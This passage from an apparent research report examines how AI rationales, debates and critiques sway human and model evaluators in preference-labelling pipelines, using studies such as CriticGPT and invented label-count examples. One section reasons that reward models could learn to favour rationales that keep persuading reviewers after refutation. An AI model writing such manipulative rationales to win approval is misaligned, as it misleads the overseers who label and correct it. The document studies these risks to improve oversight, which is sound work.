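The most reliable finding common to human and model evaluators is that a rationale with no opponent makes them more willing to approve. Cai and colleagues found this in most of their models. People who checked facts against a second AI's explanation accepted more answers than people who had the source article, and consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. Developers can expect the effect to have the same direction in people and models, but not the same size, because it differed widely even between models.

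The benefits of debate carry over less well from people to models. People corrected some of their mistakes after reading a debate, but the same debates left many models no better or worse. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Their human judges knew little about the subjects, while their AI judges knew a lot. If that is the reason, a model might benefit as people do when it judges something it doesn't know, such as how a particular shop fills its customer list.

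Findings about speaking order carry over least from one kind of judge to another. Order had large effects on small models and none on Claude Sonnet 4, and the evidence for people comes from four stories. Confidence after a debate is also a poor basis for comparing people with models. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people's confidence was some guide to their accuracy, but the instructed models were more confident when their answer matched the instruction than when it was correct.

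The psychological explanations of continued influence in people may not apply to models. Selective retrieval depends on memory, but a model judging a debate has the whole text in front of it, so it can't forget the critique before giving a verdict. It also hasn't spent half an hour checking other files on a false assumption or approved the function in front of colleagues. But the refuted rationale is still in the text too, and the results on plausible explanations show that such text can change a model's verdict. If models show residual influence, it probably has a different cause, and a remedy that works for people, such as supplying another explanation, may not work for models.

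Lingering influence is easier to test in models than in people. An experimenter can give one copy of a model the refutation alone and another copy the rationale followed by the refutation, then repeat the comparison in both orders on thousands of answers. This avoids the need for separate groups of people with different starting opinions. The result would hold for that model, but a developer whose labels come from people would still have to run the experiment on people.

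## Review pipelines that add a critique afterwards

A single critique costs less than a full debate, and developers can add one to a review process they already run. The process then has five steps:

1. An AI system gives an answer and a rationale.
2. An evaluator reads both and forms a first impression.
3. A critic, either a person or another model, looks for flaws.
4. The evaluator reads the critique and gives a final verdict.
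5. The developer stores the verdict as a preference label.

The shop's reviewer reaches the second step when they read that the list is always sorted, and the third when the message about new customers arrives. A worse critic might have missed that flaw or objected to something that was fine. Even after reading a sound critique, the reviewer might keep too much of the first impression. Research on critics has dealt mostly with the flaws they find and miss.

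### Critics that find what evaluators miss

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries of stories and articles. Paid labellers looked for flaws in summaries, alone or with up to eight critiques from the model. When a summary's human author had deliberately hidden a flaw, labellers found it 27% of the time alone and 45% with the critiques. They also rated model-written summaries lower with the critiques, at 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

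Even with help, the labellers missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The critic's limits may be part of the reason, since the researchers found signs that a model could sometimes recognise a poor summary without describing what was wrong with it.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one, then trained a model called CriticGPT on the contractors' ratings of critiques. Knowing where the bug was helped the contractors tell a critique that caught it from one that only sounded good. CriticGPT found more inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about fifty minutes on each program.

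The same researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first annotator had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

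That gap probably overstates the effect of reading a critique, because the 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had objected to, which were probably worse than average. In the other 76%, the contractors may have rightly dismissed a trivial or mistaken objection, or they may have continued to think well of a bad answer. The figures don't show how often each happened.

Neither experiment measured how much a rationale still influences people after it is refuted. Saunders and colleagues' labellers saw the critiques together with the summary, so they had no earlier verdict to revise. In their main tests on code, McAleese and colleagues kept only the program and discarded any text around it, including any explanation from ChatGPT.

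### The cost in labels

An invented example shows how missed flaws compare with lingering influence. A developer collects verdicts on 1,000 wrong answers, and reviewers who read the rationale but no critique accept 60% of them. A critic finds the flaw in 700. Reviewers who had already absorbed the rationale still accept 30% of those 700, while reviewers who read the rationale only alongside the critique accept 20%. Both groups accept 60% of the 300 answers whose flaw the critic missed. The number of wrong answers accepted is then:

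- rationale absorbed first: 300 × 0.6 + 700 × 0.3 = 180 + 210 = 390, or 39%
- rationale not absorbed first: 300 × 0.6 + 700 × 0.2 = 180 + 140 = 320, or 32%

Lingering influence accounts for 70 wrong labels, and missed flaws account for 180. A better critic would correct fewer than 180, because reviewers would still accept some of those answers after reading a critique. The next table shows what each improvement would achieve.

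| Wrong answers accepted, out of 1,000 | Rationale absorbed first | Rationale not absorbed first |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 600 | 600 |
| Critic finds 70% of flaws | 390 | 320 |
| Critic finds every flaw | 300 | 200 |

A perfect critic would save 90 of the 390 labels, and removing the lingering influence would save 70. To save 70 labels, the critic would have to find 93% of the flaws instead of 70%.

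Lingering influence also causes more wrong labels as critics improve, since it affects only answers whose flaws they find. In the example, it causes 70 wrong labels with the first critic and 100 with the perfect one. The ten-point gap between 30% and 20% is a guess, however, and lingering influence would be a minor problem if the gap were two points.

### What training on these labels could reward

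Training a model on verdicts given after a critique could teach it to write rationales that still influence reviewers after being refuted. This is an inference, as no known experiment has trained a model this way and looked for the effect.

Suppose two kinds of rationale accompany equally wrong answers. The first rests on a single premise, and reviewers accept 20% of the answers after a critic refutes it. The second gives several reasons, so reviewers who drop one still have the others, and they accept 30% after a refutation. If the critic finds 70% of the flaws in both kinds, and reviewers accept 60% of the answers whose flaws it misses, they approve 32% of the answers with the first kind and 39% with the second. A reward model trained to predict approval would score the second kind about 0.31 higher in log-odds, the scale of the Bradley–Terry scores described earlier. The language model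 would then produce more rationales of the second kind, even though nobody intended this and the answers were no better.

The same labels would give a stronger reward for flaws that the critic cannot find, because reviewers accept 60% of the answers containing them. Saunders and colleagues found fairly reassuring evidence on critics. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster.

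Critics also weaken the incentive to be wrong, since they cut wrong approvals from 600 to 390 in the example. But McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce consistent new biases into labels while removing old ones. They say the ideal test would compare final models trained with and without critiques, which was too expensive for them to run.

A developer could reduce the risk by training the reward model on answers without their rationales. The labels might still be somewhat biased, but the reward model could not learn which style of rationale had caused the bias. However, the reward model would also stop rewarding clear, true rationales.

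### When the critic is wrong

A mistaken critique can make a reviewer reject a good answer. In a study by Saunders and colleagues, the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged only 71% of the assisted labellers' critiques valid, though the figure for unassisted labellers was similar (73%). McAleese and colleagues found that critics that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more that did not exist. Their method lets a developer choose between a cautious critic and a thorough one, but they do not know which produces better labels.

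People can filter out some of an AI critic's mistakes. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them, and the critiques they submitted contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than critiques contractors wrote unaided.

Sharing a critique can also make reviewers agree without making them right. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a research paper with the help of the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial is too small to prove much, and the narrower range might reflect fairer judgment. But if the critique was wrong, a developer who treated agreement as a sign of label quality would trust the new ratings more than the original ones.

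Lingering influence has a benefit here, because a reviewer who has absorbed a sound rationale is harder to talk out of a right answer. To extend the invented example, suppose the AI system gives 3,000 right answers alongside the 1,000 wrong ones. Reviewers accept 90% of right answers when nobody objects. The critic wrongly objects to 600 of the right answers, and reviewers then accept 70% of those 600 if they had absorbed the rationale before the objection and 60% if they had not.

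| Change caused by the critic | Rationale absorbed first | Rationale not absorbed first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers no longer accepted | 210 | 280 |
| Right answers no longer accepted | 120 | 180 |
| Net gain in correct labels | 90 | 100 |

Preventing lingering influence now gains only 10 correct labels out of 4,000. If the critic wrongly objected to 750 right answers, preventing it would lose 5 correct labels. A developer needs to know how often the critic is wrong before deciding to weaken the rationale's influence on reviewers.

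A second critique can test the first. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) had people criticise a small model's answers to mathematics questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, and then criticise the model's critiques. The model's answers were right 46.1% of the time, while people were right 53.1% of the time when criticising the answers and 56.3% when criticising the critiques. The gain from the second round is small, but a reviewer may find it easier to check a specific objection than a whole solution. On an English test with a larger model, people took about 15 minutes to criticise a critique, compared with 22 to answer the question themselves.

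### Judging before seeing the AI system's answer

If the reviewer had to judge whether the function works before seeing the AI system's answer, they would probably test it on a few lists first. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which people who decided first were less likely to agree with an AI system or made better decisions with its help. Procedures of this kind also reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people disliked them.

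In one study, 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out, saw an AI system's suggestion, and decided again. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, close to the system's 73%. However, many people hardly read the explanations. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of those who received it missed it. The system had agreed with all of them in that case, so they had little reason to read on. Across all cases, people spent a little over half as long on the second decision when the system agreed with them. A critique that contradicts a reviewer's verdict will therefore probably get more attention than a rationale that supports it.

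Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, found that deciding first gave no such protection. Their 628 participants chose the best exercise for fictional people, with help from an AI system that was right 71% of the time. One group chose first and then read an explanation of why the system's choice was better than theirs. When the system was wrong, 59% of this group's final answers matched its suggestion. The figure was 58% both for people who read an ordinary explanation without deciding first and for people who read a comparison with the choice most people would make. Those who decided first also felt less competent and less free in their choices.

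This may mean an explanation tailored to the reader's own mistake is persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of deciding first. The experiment cannot confirm this because no group decided first and then saw an ordinary explanation. The wrong suggestions were also the mistakes people most often make unaided, so some participants would have chosen them anyway.

The freelancers who judged GPT-4's answers also gave their own probabilities first, but still became more confident in its wrong answers. Other ways of making people think harder have had mixed results too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people examine an AI system's plan and draft critically. Compared with no prompt, none made people significantly better at judging whether the plan and draft contained errors.

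Deciding first takes the reviewer time on every answer, including the right ones. This is most likely to be worthwhile when the reviewer can run a test or look something up. A reviewer who can only guess forms a first opinion of little value and may then defend it.

### Showing the critique with the rationale, or no rationale at all

A model critic can often finish before the reviewer opens the task. The developer can then show the critique and the rationale together, so the reviewer doesn't start reasoning from a false premise before seeing the critique.

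Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested how much the order in which people read two sources matters. For each of four products, 278 people read the description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and a few of the reviews themselves, in either order. They rated the product after each of the three. The AI summary moved ratings by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first and about 0.4 when it came second. The reviews had about the same effect in both positions, and when the summary and the reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews.

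Wang and colleagues conclude that the first source anchored people's judgment and that only the reviews could displace it. This suggests that in a review pipeline, concrete evidence can correct an AI system's first message, but a second AI-written message may be less effective. The comparison is loose because a summary that follows the reviews mostly repeats what people have read, while a critique tells them something new. Everyone also read both sources, so the experiment does not show how much of the summary's influence remained at the end.

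Showing two opposing AI explanations at once seems to make people discount both. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, people were no more accurate with conflicting explanations than with none. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Human-AI Complementarity*. In their experiments at Google DeepMind, paid raters checked sentences written by the AI model Gemini with help from an AI fact-checker. Seeing two opposing arguments didn't mislead the raters when the fact-checker was wrong, but it didn't help them when the fact-checker was right.

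Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* by showing people a model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation. On questions where the model was unsure, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's answer was right and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where it was wrong. A critique that names a flaw the reviewer can check should help more than a second explanation that favours another answer, but these experiments did not test that.

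The developer could also withhold the rationale and show only the evidence behind it. Jain and colleagues tried this on 280 sentences the fact-checker was unsure about. Raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% with the search results and selected quotations. When the fact-checker was wrong, raters who saw this evidence did about as well as unaided ones (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than unaided ones in those cases.

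An explanation can also draw attention away from the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. They could open the documents behind the verdict, and generally said these were the most useful source. When they also had an explanation, they relied on the documents less, but went back to them if the explanation seemed poor.

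Withholding the rationale lowers accuracy when the AI system is right. In those cases, Jain and colleagues' raters were 86% accurate with the reasoning and verdicts, 79.3% with only the evidence and 71.3% without help. The best arrangement changed in a later round with more experienced raters. The evidence no longer helped, and showing the full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate than unaided raters.

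If reviewers never see the rationale, the critique has to leave it out too. Telling them that "the list is not always sorted" would introduce the false premise. The critic could instead test the answer itself by giving an input on which the function fails.

### Making it easy to reject an answer

Experiments on corrected news reports suggest that a critique works better if it supplies the right explanation than if it only objects. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, CriticGPT objected to code that checked whether a file was in a permitted folder by looking at the start of its path. It explained how a user could get round the check and named a safer function. Writing such a comment takes more knowledge than objecting alone.

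Reviewers can miss more errors when they have to supply the right answer themselves. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than the others, presumably because accepting was less work. Paying for accuracy made no consistent difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI found more errors than those who liked it.

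A pipeline that lets reviewers approve with one click but requires a written reason for rejection would create the same bias towards approval, adding to any lingering influence of the rationale. Asking for an equally long reason for either verdict would remove the difference in effort but slow reviews. If reviewers write the reason before they see the critique, doing so might also strengthen their first opinion, as writing an explanation did in the firefighter experiments.

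### Second opinions and fresh reviewers

Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which a second opinion, from another AI system or from other people, reduced reliance on wrong AI advice in some situations. A second opinion is easy to get from a model, but two similar models may make the same mistake. Reviewers may also just count the opinions, as some of the weak AI judges did, unless the second one includes something they can verify.

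Giving the final verdict to a fresh reviewer deals with lingering influence more directly. This reviewer sees the answer and the critique but not the original rationale, so has no first impression to revise. However, this introduces a different bias because the reviewer hears only the critic's side, like the judge in a consultancy.

Using fresh reviewers also costs more. In the extended example, the critic objects to 700 wrong answers and 600 right ones, so the developer would pay for 1,300 extra reviews. If the fresh reviewers behaved like those who had not read the rationale first, they would accept 70 fewer wrong answers and 60 fewer right ones. The net gain of 10 correct labels would hardly justify the expense. Fresh reviewers would be a better investment where the critic is rarely wrong, or where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

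### Recording verdicts before and after the critique

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice. Twenty of them asked people for a verdict both before and after they saw the advice, which separates people who followed it from people who had already reached the same verdict. Attempts to improve people's reliance were unreliable, helping in seven studies, doing harm in five and having no clear effect in six.

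A developer could record the reviewer's verdict after the rationale and again after the critique, and ask whether the reviewer accepts the critique. This would identify cases where the reviewer accepts the critique but still approves the answer. Some of these approvals would be justified, as when the function works on any list, but the developer could send them to a fresh reviewer or give them less weight in training. That would take much less work than reviewing every disputed answer again. As with any repeated rating, giving the first verdict might change the final one.

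Asking reviewers whether the rationale influenced them would not be enough to detect its effect. Wang and colleagues' participants ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%.

To measure residual influence, the developer would still need the randomly assigned comparison groups described earlier. It would also need answers it knows to be wrong, which contractors could create by inserting bugs, as they did for CriticGPT. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the invented example, 30% against 20%, the developer would need about 300 verdicts in each group. It would need many more if the difference were smaller or if each reviewer gave several verdicts, since one person's verdicts tend to be similar.
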